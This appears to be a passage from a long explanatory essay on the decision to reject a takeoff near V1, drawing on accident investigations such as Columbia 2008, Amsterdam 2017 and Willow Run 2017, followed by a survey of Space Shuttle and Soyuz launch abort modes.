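Judgments about whether a crew was right to reject a takeoff also depend on hindsight. In March 1993 the captain of a Boeing 747 at Frankfurt saw a pair of buzzards over the runway, then heard a bang and felt the aircraft swing left. He believed he had lost both engines on that side and stopped from 177 knots, above V1, steering onto soft ground to avoid equipment beyond the runway. In fact, one bird had gone into one engine. In hindsight, a 747 with three good engines should have continued, but the captain had reason to think he had only two. The FAA concedes that no analyst can see an accident as the crew saw it, or be certain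 what would have happened if they had flown on.

One collection ends in 2003 and the other in 2008. High-speed stops continued after that, including two that led to major overruns in January 2010, at Dortmund in Germany and Yeager Airport in the United States. BCA (2019), a business-aviation magazine, still used the 2010 NLR study when it examined who should have the authority to reject a takeoff. The percentages describe an earlier generation of aircraft and training, and they may be too high or too low for today's.

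### How long pilots take

In 17 per cent of the NLR cases up to 1993, and 11 per cent afterwards, the crew had decided before V1 to stop but did not begin stopping until after it.

Qantas measured the delay in a simulator in 1970. Its pilots began what they took to be a normal takeoff, and an engine failed without warning just before V1. According to van Es, 86 per cent of the first calls came within two seconds of the failure, but 35 per cent of the pilots took two seconds or more to act after the call, including 17 per cent who took more than four. The certified calculation may allow only one second for the call and the action together.

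Harris and Khan tested 16 professional pilots in a simulator at a range of speeds (*Response time to reject a takeoff*, 2018, first published in 2003). According to the NLR account, someone called for a stop and the researchers timed the pilot's reaction, with V1 at 141 knots. The pilots responded faster as the speed rose, until just before V1, where their response times increased sharply. A plausible explanation is that a pilot close to V1 has to work out whether stopping is still allowed, whereas at 100 knots it clearly is. The group was small, the simulator was simple, and the study timed single pilots rather than whole crews. If the finding holds for real takeoffs, though, pilots are slowest to respond at the speeds where a delay is most dangerous.

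Delays of similar length occurred in five actual accidents. The first two columns of times are from Van Es, and the last column is based on an assumed acceleration of 4 knots a second.

| Accident | From recognition to call | From call to first action | Total | Speed gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 s | 1.5 s | 4.0 s | 16 knots |
| 2 | 2.0 s | 1.0 s | 3.0 s | 12 knots |
| 3 | 1.0 s | 3.0 s | 4.0 s | 16 knots |
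| 4 | 0.5 s | 0.3 s | 0.8 s | 3 knots |
| 5 | 1.3 s | 0.8 s | 2.1 s | 8 knots |

Slow crews are more likely to have accidents, so these times probably overstate the usual delay. But they leave out the time before anyone recognised the problem. In the earlier example, the decision deadline of 146 knots falls to 138 for a crew that needs three seconds, and to 134 for one that needs four.

Problems that develop gradually are even harder to handle. In one accident described in the pilot guide, the crew noticed a vibration at 120 knots, and it grew worse. By the time the captain took control and began to stop, four to eight seconds had passed and the aircraft was just beyond V1. It ran off the end of the runway at 35 knots and came to rest with its nose in a swamp. Two tyres had failed, and the aircraft was destroyed. The crew could have stopped safely when they first noticed the vibration, but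 they had little reason then to think it was serious.

### Who should call the stop

Pilots usually take turns flying, so the first officer has the controls on many takeoffs, but most airlines let only the captain reject a takeoff. The NTSB noted in 1990 that the first officer had been flying in many of the accidents, and suggested that crews had lost time while the captain took over.

In September 1989, a Boeing 737 ran off the end of a wet runway at New York's LaGuardia airport and into Bowery Bay after a rejected takeoff (Flight Safety Foundation, 1991). The aircraft drifted left after the first officer began the takeoff, and the captain helped to steer. The crew later heard a bang and a rumbling noise, and the captain took control and rejected the takeoff. According to the FAA's guide, which evidently describes the same accident, two people died, the stop began 5 knots above V1, and the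 change to full braking was slower than expected. The rudder was trimmed fully to the left when the takeoff began.

One possible remedy is to let whoever is flying make the stop, and Boeing compared this with other arrangements in a 737 simulator. Roberson and Shontz (1992), in *A Study of Decision Making and Performance in Rejected Takeoffs*, put 24 Boeing instructors and 24 pilots from five airlines through eight situations close to V1, varying the order so that practice would not distort the results. The crews had the least runway left when the first officer both called the stop and carried it out. Boeing therefore recommended that the captain always do both, and many airlines adopted the rule, including some that fly other makes of aircraft.

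The original evidence for the rule was limited. Van Es points out that the first officer called and carried out the stop in only six trials, and that no real first officers took part, since an experienced Boeing captain played the role. Boeing had also tested only one aircraft type. It later repeated the tests with a large group of pilots from one airline, including real first officers, and became more confident in its recommendation.

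Apart from any difference in stopping distance, the rule has a practical advantage because both pilots know in advance whose decision counts. Some airlines also reduce the handover problem by having the captain control the thrust levers even when the first officer is steering. The captain can then begin the stop without first taking over the whole aircraft, but neither measure helps if the captain makes the wrong decision.

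### Columbia, 2008

Shortly before midnight on 19 September 2008, a chartered Learjet 60 with two pilots and four passengers began its takeoff from Columbia, South Carolina. The NTSB's *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2010) uses the cockpit voice recorder, the sound of the engines and tyres, and debris on the runway to reconstruct what followed.

The captain, who was flying, had about 35 hours in the Learjet 60, eight of them in command. The first officer had about 300. In her briefing, the captain said the runway was long and listed the faults for which she would stop "after V-one and before V-two". The first officer asked whether she meant between 80 knots and V1, and she agreed. The NTSB concluded that she had misspoken and understood the rule.

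V1 was 136 knots of airspeed. The first officer called it at a groundspeed of about 131 knots, which was close to the right moment because there was a light headwind. The first tyre disintegrated a second and a half later.

| Seconds after the noise began | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | A loud rumbling began at about 138 knots over the ground, with some 6,100 feet of runway left |
| 0.4 | The first officer said "go" |
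| 1.0 | He repeated it three times |
| 2.0 | The captain asked "go?" and reduced power for about a second, then increased it again for about a second |
| 5.0 | With the power coming down again, she said that they were not going |
| 7.5 | She said "full out", probably meaning that the thrust reversers had deployed; braking began within a second |
| 9.6 | A warning tone sounded as the aircraft's systems switched to their in-flight setting |
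| about 17 | The first officer said to shut the engines off |
| 24 | He told the control tower that they were going off the end |

The captain first reduced power about two seconds after the noise, no slower than most of the crews in van Es's list. She lost more time by changing her mind. The aircraft was moving at about 140 knots and covered nearly 1,200 feet without braking in the five seconds before she committed to stopping.

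The NTSB considered whether the captain had stopped because she thought the aircraft was out of control. It had swerved to the right, and she would have felt this more directly than the first officer did. But marks on the runway showed that she had straightened it, and her question and the brief increase in power suggested that she was still considering taking off. The NTSB concluded that the stop went against her training. That seems right, though it relies on inferring a pilot's thoughts from two or three seconds of sound. Allowing for the headwind, the airspeed was about 144 knots when the tyre failed, one knot below the speed for raising the nose. The investigators found no fault in the engines or flight controls.

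Pieces of tyre then damaged the landing gear sensors or their wiring, which made stopping harder in a way neither pilot could have expected. The doors that produce reverse thrust on a Learjet 60 stay open only while these sensors indicate that the aircraft is on the ground. The doors closed, but the captain's levers were still set for full reverse, and the engine computers treated that setting as a demand for nearly full forward power. The aircraft accelerated towards the end of the runway. To reduce the thrust, she would have had to push down the levers she was relying on to stop, and she had no warning light to prompt her to do so.

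The aircraft was still moving at more than about 100 knots when it left the thousand-foot safety area beyond the runway. It hit an embankment across a road and caught fire. Both pilots and two of the four passengers died, and the other two were seriously injured. All four tyres had failed within nine seconds, and some of the hydraulic fluid for the brakes had leaked, so the NTSB could not determine whether the crew would have stopped in time if the reversers had worked.

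An FAA flight test manager told the investigators about an earlier case of the same kind of failure that ended safely. All four main tyres of a Learjet 55 came apart after V1 during takeoff at Orlando, and the crew stopped because they feared that the pieces would enter an engine. The reversers worked, and the aircraft came to rest after about 9,300 feet on a 12,000-foot runway. The runway at Columbia was only about 8,600 feet long.

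The NTSB named the captain's decision to stop and the operator's poor maintenance of the tyres as the probable causes. Probably nobody had checked the tyres for about three weeks, and they had lost an estimated 36 per cent of their pressure. The contributing causes included the design of the reversers and the industry's inadequate training for tyre failures.

Eighteen years after the 1990 study, these pilots' written guidance on when to stop was still based entirely on engine failures. The 1990 recommendations had concerned scheduled airlines, and the FAA's later circular on takeoff training only advised charter companies to follow it where applicable. The Columbia operator had used a Boeing video, which its director of operations understood to mean that pilots should not make high-speed stops. But the captain had not practised continuing a takeoff after hearing a tyre break up just after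 V1. The test manager who had been through this at Orlando doubted that a simulator could reproduce it accurately.

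## When the decision speed is wrong or the aircraft cannot fly

The captain at Columbia had a correct V1 and, as far as the investigators could tell, an aircraft that would have flown. Other crews have had only one of the two. If someone enters the wrong weight, thrust or runway position, the computed V1 can be wrong for the takeoff, and a crew that follows it exactly can still run out of runway or fail to climb. A correct V1 can also be unsafe to follow, because the calculation assumes that the aircraft can fly with at most one engine out. Crews can catch a data error with a careful check before the aircraft moves, but they may not discover a fault that prevents flight until the pilot tries to raise the nose.

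### A weight 70 tonnes too low

On 21 April 2017 a Boeing 777 with 343 passengers was about to leave Amsterdam for Toronto. The Dutch Safety Board's *Erroneous takeoff performance calculation, Boeing 777* (2020) reports that the flight papers reached the ground staff half an hour late. The load controller, who supplies the crew with the aircraft's weights, was short of time when one passenger failed to appear. The controller subtracted 100 kilograms from the printed figures by hand instead of asking for a new loadsheet, and wrote the new takeoff weight as 229,075 kilograms rather than 299,075.

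The captain signed the sheet and read the weight aloud. Each pilot had an electronic flight bag, a cockpit computer that calculates takeoff speeds and thrust. Under Boeing's manuals, the pilots were to do the calculation independently and compare results. The first officer typed in the weight he heard, so the two results matched. Comparing them could have caught a typing error by one pilot, but not a wrong weight that both had used.

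The flight management system, the aircraft's main navigation and performance computer, had the correct weight of about 299,400 kilograms, which it had calculated by adding the fuel to the weight of the loaded aircraft. It had also calculated takeoff speeds 10 to 12 knots higher than those from the flight bags, when the usual difference is a few knots. The first officer deselected these speeds and entered the lower ones, and neither pilot noticed the discrepancy. The flight bag could display a caution if its weight differed too much from the flight management system's, but the investigators could not establish whether it had done so.

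During the takeoff, the captain felt that the aircraft was "sloppy" and slow to accelerate, but he did not add thrust. The tail scraped the runway as the nose came up. Air traffic control told the crew about the scrape, and they dumped fuel and landed safely back at Amsterdam.

### What the error did to both halves of V1

Airlines reduce engine wear by using the lowest thrust that the takeoff calculation allows. An error that makes the aircraft seem lighter than it is therefore lowers the thrust as well as the takeoff speeds.

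Boeing calculated for the investigators what would have happened if the crew had had to stop or continue at their V1 of 152 knots. Stopping from that speed with both engines running and no reverse thrust would have taken 10,798 feet, which is 66 feet more than they had. With full reverse thrust, the aircraft would have stopped 169 feet before the end. Continuing after an engine failure would have been much worse, because the aircraft could not have climbed on the reduced thrust of the other engine until the landing gear was up. After that, it would have gained less than one foot for every hundred feet travelled, while the departure route required 3.3 feet.

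On this takeoff, the V1 definition was nearly right about stopping but wrong about continuing. A crew that lost an engine just after 152 knots and followed the rule would have continued a takeoff that the aircraft could not complete at that thrust. They might have saved it by pushing the good engine to full power, but only if they had realised that the thrust setting was too low.

Calculating for the wrong runway position can leave a crew with less runway than they expect. At Lisbon in December 2015, a crew started their takeoff from an intersection partway along the runway, apparently after calculating for a different starting point. They noticed how little runway remained only shortly before they raised the nose. The Dutch Safety Board believes such errors are more common than the official lists show, because airlines investigate many of them privately and some crews never notice them.

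### Comparing actual acceleration with expected

The Amsterdam pilots might have caught the error on the runway if they had known how quickly the aircraft should gain speed. A takeoff performance monitoring system calculates the expected acceleration, measures the actual acceleration, and alerts the crew if the aircraft falls too far short.

For a given thrust, acceleration is roughly inversely proportional to mass. Ignoring drag and friction, an aircraft that weighs 299,075 kilograms instead of 229,075 gains speed at about 77 per cent of the expected rate. If it should gain 4 knots a second, it gains only 3.1. After 20 seconds it is doing 61 knots instead of 80, and an alert then would leave the crew plenty of runway to stop easily.

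Whether the system catches the error depends largely on which weight it uses. The 777's flight management system had the correct weight, so a monitor that combined it with the reduced thrust setting would have accurately predicted the slow acceleration and given no alert. To catch the error, the monitor would have to use the weight from the takeoff calculation, or check whether the acceleration was sufficient for the runway.

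Some errors leave the acceleration unchanged. An aircraft that starts from the wrong intersection speeds up normally but has less runway ahead, so the monitor also needs the aircraft's position and the runway's length. Acceleration also doesn't show how well the tyres will grip in a stop or whether the elevators will lift the nose.

A working group at EUROCAE, which writes European standards for aviation equipment, began studying these systems in 2012. It concluded in 2015 that a standard was not yet feasible, partly because aircraft lacked live data on factors such as runway conditions. Airbus went ahead with a simpler function that warns of abnormally low acceleration, introducing it on the A380 in 2018 and later offering it on the A350. Boeing said in 2020 that it was developing its own system.

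Fitting such equipment was still voluntary in Europe in the first half of 2026. EASA, the European regulator, proposes in *Take-off performance parameters and position errors* (2025) to require monitoring on new designs of large aircraft and on some existing types still in production. EUROCAE and its US counterpart RTCA are jointly writing the technical standard, which was still in draft according to minutes from RTCA (2026). EASA had not yet answered the comments on its proposal, and the UK regulator had not decided whether to make the system compulsory. At an October 2025 meeting, according to RTCA (2026), Airbus pointed out that EASA's draft guidance calls for comparing expected and actual performance, which is easier than predicting the distance the aircraft will need.

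An onboard weighing system would have revealed the Amsterdam error at the gate. EUROCAE published a standard for these systems in 2019, but airlines do not have to install them, and this 777 had none.

### Ameristar 9363: an elevator that would not move

On 8 March 2017 a chartered MD-83 with 110 passengers and six crew began its takeoff in strong winds at Willow Run airport in Ypsilanti, Michigan. There was nothing wrong with its V1, but the aircraft could not fly because its right elevator, one of the two hinged surfaces on the tail that raise and lower the nose, had jammed.

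On an MD-83, the pilot's control column moves a small tab on each elevator, and air flowing over the tab moves the elevator. A pilot can therefore move the column freely on the ground even when an elevator is stuck. Wind had pushed one of this aircraft's elevators beyond its normal range while the aircraft was parked downwind of a hangar, and a linkage had locked it there. The NTSB noted that crews flying this type had no way to check for a jam before takeoff.

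The aircraft accelerated normally, so the crew had no reason to stop before V1. Because of the wind, they had also decided to raise the nose at a higher speed than usual, which delayed their discovery of the problem. *Elevator Malfunctions In MD-83's Rejected Takeoff* (Sanderson, 2017), which drew on the first recorder data, reports that the nose did not rise at 152 knots. The aircraft accelerated for another five seconds, to 166 knots, before the captain began to stop, and it reached 173 knots before it slowed. By then, according to GlobalSpec, he was 12 seconds past V1. The aircraft came to rest about 1,000 feet beyond the end of the runway, and one passenger had a minor injury.

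In still air, the aircraft would have covered about 1,340 feet of runway in those five seconds, more than the length of the overrun. But pulling for five seconds with no result also gave the captain good reason to believe that the aircraft would not fly. One second would not have been enough, because an aircraft that is slow to respond for that long may still fly.

*MCDONNELL DOUGLAS MD80*, from RecallCheck, reproduces the NTSB's finding that the captain's decision to stop was "timely and appropriate". The NTSB also credited the check airman, the pilot supervising him, for following procedure after the captain called the stop, and the properly sized safety area beyond the runway.

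In May 2020, Boeing sent operators a preflight procedure for finding a jammed elevator. NTSB's *Jammed Flight Control and Failure to Implement Preflight Procedure* describes a later runway excursion by an MD-80-series aircraft whose elevators had jammed. The first officer did not use the new check because he did not know about it, and the operator, Everts Air Cargo, had not downloaded the bulletin.

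### Concorde and UPS 2976

The Ameristar captain was still on the ground, with a clear area ahead, when he learned that his aircraft would not fly, but two other crews had no such opportunity.

On 25 July 2000 an Air France Concorde taking off from Paris ran over a strip of metal that had fallen from another aircraft. A tyre burst at about 175 knots, some 25 knots above V1, and a piece of the tyre hit the underside of the wing. Fuel poured from a tank and caught fire, and the two left engines lost thrust. The pilots could feel the swerve but could not see the flames. The control tower reported the flames at about the time the captain began to raise the nose. The aircraft left the ground, failed to gain speed or height, and crashed into a hotel, killing all 109 people on board and four on the ground.

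The BEA, France's accident investigation bureau, concluded that the fire would have brought the aircraft down even with all four engines working. But it calculated that if the crew had begun to stop when they raised the nose, the burning aircraft would have run off the runway at high speed. So the crew may have had no way to save everyone. When they decided, they knew they had engine trouble above V1, and they had been trained to continue in that situation.

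UPS flight 2976, a three-engine MD-11 freighter, crashed at Louisville, Kentucky, on 4 November 2025 after its left engine tore away from the wing, along with the pylon that held it. The accident killed the three crew members and 12 people on the ground. AVbrief's *NTSB Releases Video of UPS MD-11 Engine Separation* includes a timed transcript of the cockpit recording.

| Seconds after the V1 call | On the recording |
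|---|---|
| 0 | The monitoring pilot calls V1 |
| 4 | He calls for the nose to come up |
| 6 | He calls V2 |
| 7 | A high-pitched ringing begins |
| 11 | A low thump |
| 13 | The other pilot asks what the problem is |
| 24 | The monitoring pilot calls for full power, and the other replies that it is already set |
| 33 | The recording ends |

The crew heard nothing unusual until seven seconds after V1, when they were already raising the nose. NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update*, issued in January 2026, reports normal flight data from the aircraft and all its engines until about 13 seconds after the V1 call, when the aircraft was moving at 184 knots over the ground. Stopping from that speed would take nearly 1,500 metres at the braking rate in the earlier example, and the pilots would first have had to lower the nose. The pilots' question suggests that they did not know an engine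 had come off the wing.

An MD-11 should be able to climb on two engines, but the UPS aircraft got no higher than about 30 feet. The NTSB is still studying why. The centre engine's speed fluctuated slightly after the separation, and investigators are also examining how losing the engine and pylon affected the aircraft's handling. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* compares the accident with American Airlines flight 191 in 1979. That aircraft, a DC-10, which is a related type, lost its left engine, the pylon and about three feet of the wing's leading edge while taking off from Chicago. It climbed to about 325 feet before it rolled over. AVbrief expected the final report on the UPS crash later in 2026.

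Fatigue cracks had broken a bearing in the mount at the rear of the pylon. People outside the cockpit had known for years that this part was weak. In a 2011 letter to operators, Boeing described four earlier failures of this kind of bearing and judged that such failures would not endanger a flight. By the time of the NTSB's May 2026 hearing, investigators had counted ten, according to the aviation news site AVweb. *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed* (Funk, 2026) reports that UPS blamed Boeing's assessment for its own decision not to require closer inspections, and that Boeing has acknowledged misjudging the risk.

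### When a late stop is worth the risk

Above V1, the crew must choose between two dangerous actions without knowing for certain whether the aircraft will fly. Let p be the probability that it cannot. Continuing leads to a loss A if the aircraft cannot fly and a smaller loss B if it can. B is above zero, because the crew still have to land a damaged aircraft. Stopping late leads to a loss C, which depends mainly on the runway left and what lies beyond it. The expected loss from continuing is

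p × A + (1 − p) × B

and stopping is better if C is smaller than that. Rearranged, the crew should stop if

p > (C − B) / (A − B)

Nobody has measured these losses. For illustration only, set A at 100 and B at 1, and vary C:

| Ground at and beyond the runway end | C | Stop if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Long runway, probably no overrun | 5 | 4% |
| Overrun into a level safety area | 20 | 19% |
| Overrun into an embankment or buildings | 60 | 60% |
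| As bad as crashing after takeoff | 100 | never |

The same fault can therefore justify a stop at one airport and not at another. Airports can lower C by building safety areas, as Willow Run had done. The formula also uses the same C whether or not the aircraft could have flown. That is wrong for cases like Concorde's, where the fire that made flight impossible would also have made an overrun deadlier.

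Unflyable aircraft are rare, so p starts very low, and most alarming signs do little to raise it. Suppose, again only for illustration, that one aircraft in 1,000 with a serious fault above V1 cannot fly. Suppose also that 90 per cent of those produce a loud bang and heavy shaking, but so do 30 per cent of the aircraft that can fly. A crew that hears the bang should then put p at about 0.3 per cent:

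0.001 × 0.9 / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.3) = 0.003

This is far below every threshold in the table. Suppose instead that the nose has not moved after several seconds of firm pulling, which happens with 95 per cent of the unflyable aircraft and one in 10,000 of the others. The same calculation then gives a probability of about 90 per cent that the aircraft cannot fly. The captains at Columbia and Willow Run both rejected the take-off well above V1, but the Columbia captain did so after hearing a tyre burst, and the Willow Run captain after trying and failing to raise the nose.

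### A firm rule or the captain's judgment

The illustrative losses also show how reliable crews would have to be for discretion to beat a rule of always continuing. With C at 20, each right stop reduces the loss by 80 and each wrong one increases it by 19, so discretion would still be better if crews made four wrong stops for every right one. With C at 60, a right stop reduces the loss by 40 and a wrong one increases it by 59, so crews would need about three right stops for every two wrong ones. In the Dutch collection of stops after V1, crews were wrong somewhat more often than right, which would be reliable enough with C at 20 but not at 60. However, the collection is too selective to settle whether discretion is better.

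Crews have no time for this arithmetic on the runway. *Go / No-Go* (Shieff, 2021) argues that pilots have particular trouble recognising when an aircraft cannot fly, and often take a burst tyre as a sign that it cannot. With a firm rule, they do not have to make that judgment. The rule also lets captains take their hand off the thrust levers at V1, so they cannot close the levers on impulse.

A startling moment can lead a pilot to abort a takeoff after V1, as happened at East Midlands airport in England in February 2020. AeroInside's *Jet2 B738 at East Midlands on Feb 9th 2020* (2020) reports the British investigators' findings. A Boeing 737 lost 13 knots of airspeed in a gust near V1 and then swung to the right. The captain saw the speed falling, believed he was below V1 and called the stop five seconds after the automatic V1 callout. The aircraft stopped with 600 metres of runway left.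 Neither pilot had called V1 aloud, and the airline wondered whether the captain still had his hand on the thrust levers.

Boeing said that crews who encounter windshear, a sudden change in the wind, are more likely to be safe if they continue the takeoff, and that the commander alone is responsible for the decision. The captain had reason to doubt his speed, because windshear changes the relation between airspeed and distance covered, and V1 is useful only while that relation holds. But the good outcome was due in large part to the length of the runway.

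The argument for discretion rests mainly on the Willow Run accident. If the captain had treated V1 as absolute, he would have kept accelerating in an aircraft that could not fly, and hit whatever lay beyond the airport at more than 170 knots. A list of reasons to stop could not have included the aircraft's fault, because no one on the flight deck could have identified it.

The better rule is probably that crews continue after V1 through bangs, vibration and warning lights, and stop only if the aircraft fails to respond when the pilot tries to raise the nose. This exception would have covered the MD-83 and the badly loaded aircraft among the 97 overruns whose nose would not rise, while giving the Columbia captain no grounds to stop. It would have made no difference to the Concorde or UPS crews, whose aircraft did leave the ground. Pilots could practise it in a simulator, where an instructor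 can easily make the nose stay down.

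## Abort modes in spaceflight

A takeoff has one main limit, V1, but a launch to orbit has a series of them. At each limit, one abort mode ends, while others may still be available or about to become available. Mission planners calculate these times in advance. The Space Shuttle, which NASA flew from 1981 to 2011, needed an elaborate set of abort modes because it had no escape capsule. In most emergencies the crew had to land the whole orbiter on a runway or continue to orbit.

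### Before the boosters light

The last decisions on the ground began with a poll during a planned hold, with nine minutes left in the Shuttle countdown. Each team responsible for the launch had to answer "go" before the countdown could resume. This is the reverse of the rule at V1, because a rocket on the pad loses little by waiting. According to NASA's *Ascent/Aborts Flight Procedures Handbook* (2005), the hold was half an hour longer for missions with very short launch windows, which gave the teams time to deal with faults in ground equipment.

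The Space Shuttle's onboard computers started its three main engines 6.6 seconds before liftoff. If all three passed 90 per cent thrust, the computers lit the two solid rocket boosters when the countdown reached zero. If not, they shut the engines down and the Shuttle stayed on the pad. This happened on five missions, most recently in August 1994, when the engines stopped 1.9 seconds before the boosters would have lit.

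Nobody can turn off a solid rocket, so lighting the boosters was the first point of no return. The crew could not begin any abort until the boosters burned out two minutes later.

### The Shuttle's routes to safety

NASA called an abort "intact" if it ended on a planned runway or in a lower orbit. There were four intact abort modes. The table gives typical times for the failure of one main engine, though these varied from flight to flight.

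| Abort mode | Destination | Time of engine failure | What had to work | Radio call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return to launch site | Kennedy Space Center, about 25 minutes after liftoff | Liftoff to about 4 minutes | Two engines, a turn in mid-flight, release of the fuel tank | "Negative return" ended it |
| Transatlantic landing | Spain or France, about 35 minutes after liftoff | About 2½ to 5 minutes | Two engines, a gliding re-entry, an open airfield | A "two-engine" call opened it; "press to ATO" replaced it |
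| Abort once around | A US runway after one orbit, about 90 minutes after liftoff | A few seconds at about 5 minutes | Two engines, the smaller orbital engines, re-entry | Also replaced by "press to ATO" |
| Abort to orbit (ATO) | A temporary orbit about 105 nautical miles up | From about 5 minutes | Two engines and the orbital engines | "Press to MECO" (main engine cutoff) meant the planned cutoff was within reach |

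"Negative return" was the only call that meant the crew had lost an abort option, while the others meant that a better one had become available. The crew needed the calls because the guidance software steered towards a target without calculating whether there was enough propellant to reach it. They also carried a card listing the limits in case the radio failed.

To return to the launch site, the Shuttle first had to fly farther away to burn propellant, because it could safely drop its external tank only when less than 2 per cent of the propellant was left. After the boosters separated, it kept climbing, then turned at about 10 degrees a second so that its engines thrust against its motion. The engines cancelled its outward speed and pushed it back towards Florida. About 20 seconds before engine cutoff, it pitched its nose down so that the tank would fall clear.

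To find the moment to turn, the computer repeatedly calculated how much the vehicle would weigh at the end if it turned immediately. In simplified form:

final mass = present mass × e^(−Δv / c)

Here Δv is the total change in velocity needed to get home, and c is the speed of the engine exhaust. Suppose, for illustration, that the vehicle weighs 600 tonnes, the orbiter and empty tank weigh 140 tonnes, c is 4.4 km/s, and turning now would need a Δv of 5 km/s. The final mass would be 193 tonnes, which leaves 53 tonnes of propellant in the tank. That is far too much, so the vehicle flies on before turning.

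Suppose instead that the Shuttle has burned another 150 tonnes on the way out before the engine fails. It now weighs 450 tonnes, and because it is moving faster it needs a Δv of about 6.3. The formula gives a final mass of 107 tonnes, less than the orbiter and empty tank weigh, so the fuel would run out before the Shuttle got home. The point of no return is where the final mass equals the empty weight. The Shuttle reaches it quickly because it burns fuel to gain outward speed and must then burn more to cancel that speed.

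NASA allowed 15 seconds for the decision to abort when it calculated this mode, so the resulting limit was a decision deadline.

No Shuttle crew ever flew a return-to-launch-site abort. NASA considered making the first flight a test of the maneuver, but the commander, John Young, refused and compared the idea to Russian roulette.

### Choosing between open modes

Between about two and a half and four minutes after liftoff, a crew that lost an engine could either turn back or cross the Atlantic. Crossing was safer for an engine failure, but turning back put the crew on the ground sooner, which mattered if something else was failing too. Once the crew had heard that they could reach Europe on two engines, they delayed any return to Florida until 3 minutes 40 seconds, in case a further problem made the crossing preferable.

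The type of fault could also rule out an otherwise available abort mode. Abort to orbit gave the crew at least a day to study a weak engine, but a crew losing cabin air needed to land sooner. If cabin pressure was falling by more than 0.08 pounds per square inch per minute, the crew had to land after one orbit. At exactly that rate, the nitrogen supply would last until a landing on the third orbit.

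Crews could sometimes postpone the choice between an abort to orbit and an abort once around. If the main engines had cut off at too low a speed, the crew could use the first burn of the orbital engines to aim for a path that suited both. The crew and Mission Control then had until the second burn to decide.

From April 2002, NASA also planned to delay some transatlantic aborts. On flights to the International Space Station, the Shuttle's path ran near the east coast of North America. If one engine failed, the crew would stay near the coast and steer for Europe only once two engines were almost certain to reach the European runway, or one engine alone could reach some runway across the ocean. If a second engine failed before then, they might still land at an airfield on the American side. NASA judged that this greatly improved the chances after a second failure and had very little downside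 elsewhere.

A transatlantic abort also depended on which landing sites were available. NASA dropped Banjul in The Gambia in 2002 to save money, and it replaced Ben Guerir in Morocco with Istres in France because of the political climate. For most flights, the need to keep the Shuttle's discarded fuel tank from coming down on populated land set the earliest moment for an abort to orbit.

### Periods with no survivable abort

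The space shuttle's abort modes covered the loss of one engine at any point in the ascent. If two or three engines failed early, the crew had to fly what NASA called a contingency abort. Until 1986 that would usually have killed them, because the orbiter could not survive a landing on water and the crew could not bail out. After the loss of Challenger that year, NASA gave crews parachutes and an escape pole, and wrote software for flying the orbiter on one engine or none. If the orbiter could not reach a runway, the crew would put it into a steady glide, blow the hatch at about 30,000 feet and jump.

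To get that far, the orbiter had to survive its fall back into the atmosphere. If it lost all thrust at high altitude and relatively low speed, it would drop steeply and have to pull out in thick air, where the forces could break it or overpower its controls. Engineers called the parts of the ascent where this would happen black zones. The danger was greatest if all three engines stopped between 8,000 and 12,000 feet per second (2.4 to 3.7 kilometres per second).

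The size of a black zone depended on the cargo. For STS-48, which carried a heavy payload towards the rear, it could extend from 7,000 to 18,000 feet per second. STS-47 had none after the boosters separated. NASA simulated all three engines failing at 11,600 feet per second on STS-47 and on STS-49, which was heavy like STS-48. STS-47 survived easily. The loads on STS-49's control surfaces exceeded their breaking point, and the orbiter barely recovered, only because the simulator could not model the surfaces breaking.

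On STS-1 and STS-26, planners used a steeper climb than usual to cover gaps in which losing one engine would have left no intact abort. They later found that the extra height created black zones if two engines failed. The steeper climb also reduced payload by thousands of pounds, and NASA abandoned it. That decision was probably right, but it depended on how large the original gaps were, because a single failure is much more likely than a double one.

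Speed also mattered in a contingency abort. The normal sequence for releasing the tank during a return to the launch site took at least 12 seconds after engine cutoff, according to the *Contingency Abort Training Manual*, and the orbiter might not have that long. Engineers added a fast sequence that took about three seconds. In flight, a coloured label on the crew's display showed which manoeuvre the computer would fly if a second engine failed at that moment.

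By 2005 NASA knew of no black zones for two failed engines, but it had not fully mapped those for three. The programme had spent little or nothing on such analysis, and nobody had worked out how recent software changes affected the zones. After stronger struts were installed between the orbiter and the tank, NASA reclassified a triple engine failure during the booster phase as survivable by bailout, although it had not completed the official simulations. The neglect is understandable because three engines were unlikely to fail together, but it left crews relying partly on guesswork about which failures they could survive.

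Work on the Space Shuttle's main engines would not have helped if a booster failed. On 28 January 1986, hot gas leaked through a joint in Challenger's right-hand booster, and the vehicle broke up 73 seconds after liftoff. Even with a warning, the seven people on board would have had no abort mode during the two minutes that the boosters burned.

### Aborts that happened

STS-51-F, launched on 29 July 1985, was the only Shuttle mission to abort after liftoff. Computers had stopped an earlier launch attempt on the pad seventeen days before. About three and a half minutes into the flight, one of two temperature sensors on the centre engine failed. The other failed about two minutes later and gave a false high reading, so the engine's computer shut down a healthy engine. Mission Control called an abort to orbit, the commander selected it with a switch and a button, and the crew spent about eight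 days in a lower orbit than planned.

About eight minutes after liftoff, the sensors on a second engine began to fail as the first engine's had. Jenny Howard, the flight controller responsible for the engines, recognised the pattern and had the crew disable the automatic shutdown. Losing the second engine then would probably have led to a landing in Europe, although accounts of the flight sometimes suggest that she saved the crew from certain death. The orbiter would have been unable to cross the Atlantic only if the second engine had failed within about 69 seconds of the first, and that period had passed. She was still right to disable the shutdown, although the engine could have exploded if it really had been overheating.

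Three Soyuz crews have aborted during launch or on the pad. The crew can escape the rocket in their capsule, which has a tower of solid motors on its nose to pull it away early in the flight. On 5 April 1975, nearly five minutes into Vasily Lazarev and Oleg Makarov's flight, the rocket's second stage failed to separate cleanly from the third. The third stage lit with the spent stage still attached and was pushed off course. The guidance system detected the deviation and triggered an abort about six seconds later. The tower had already been jettisoned, so the spacecraft used its own engine, but the rocket was by then pointing towards the ground and the burn drove the crew downwards. Both men survived more than 20 g, against the 15 g expected in an abort at that stage, and landed on a snowy mountainside 21 minutes after launch.

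On 26 September 1983, fire broke out at the base of a rocket about a minute and a half before Vladimir Titov and Gennady Strekalov were due to launch. They could not fire the escape tower themselves, and the flames had burned through the control cables, so people on the ground had to send the command by radio. To protect the crew from being launched off the pad by mistake, two operators in separate rooms had to press their buttons within five seconds of each other. The whole delay reportedly lasted between 10 and 20 seconds. The tower fired, the rocket exploded seconds later, and the capsule came down about four kilometres away. The two-operator requirement was a reasonable protection against false alarms, which must be far more common than fires, but in this case it used up almost all the available time.

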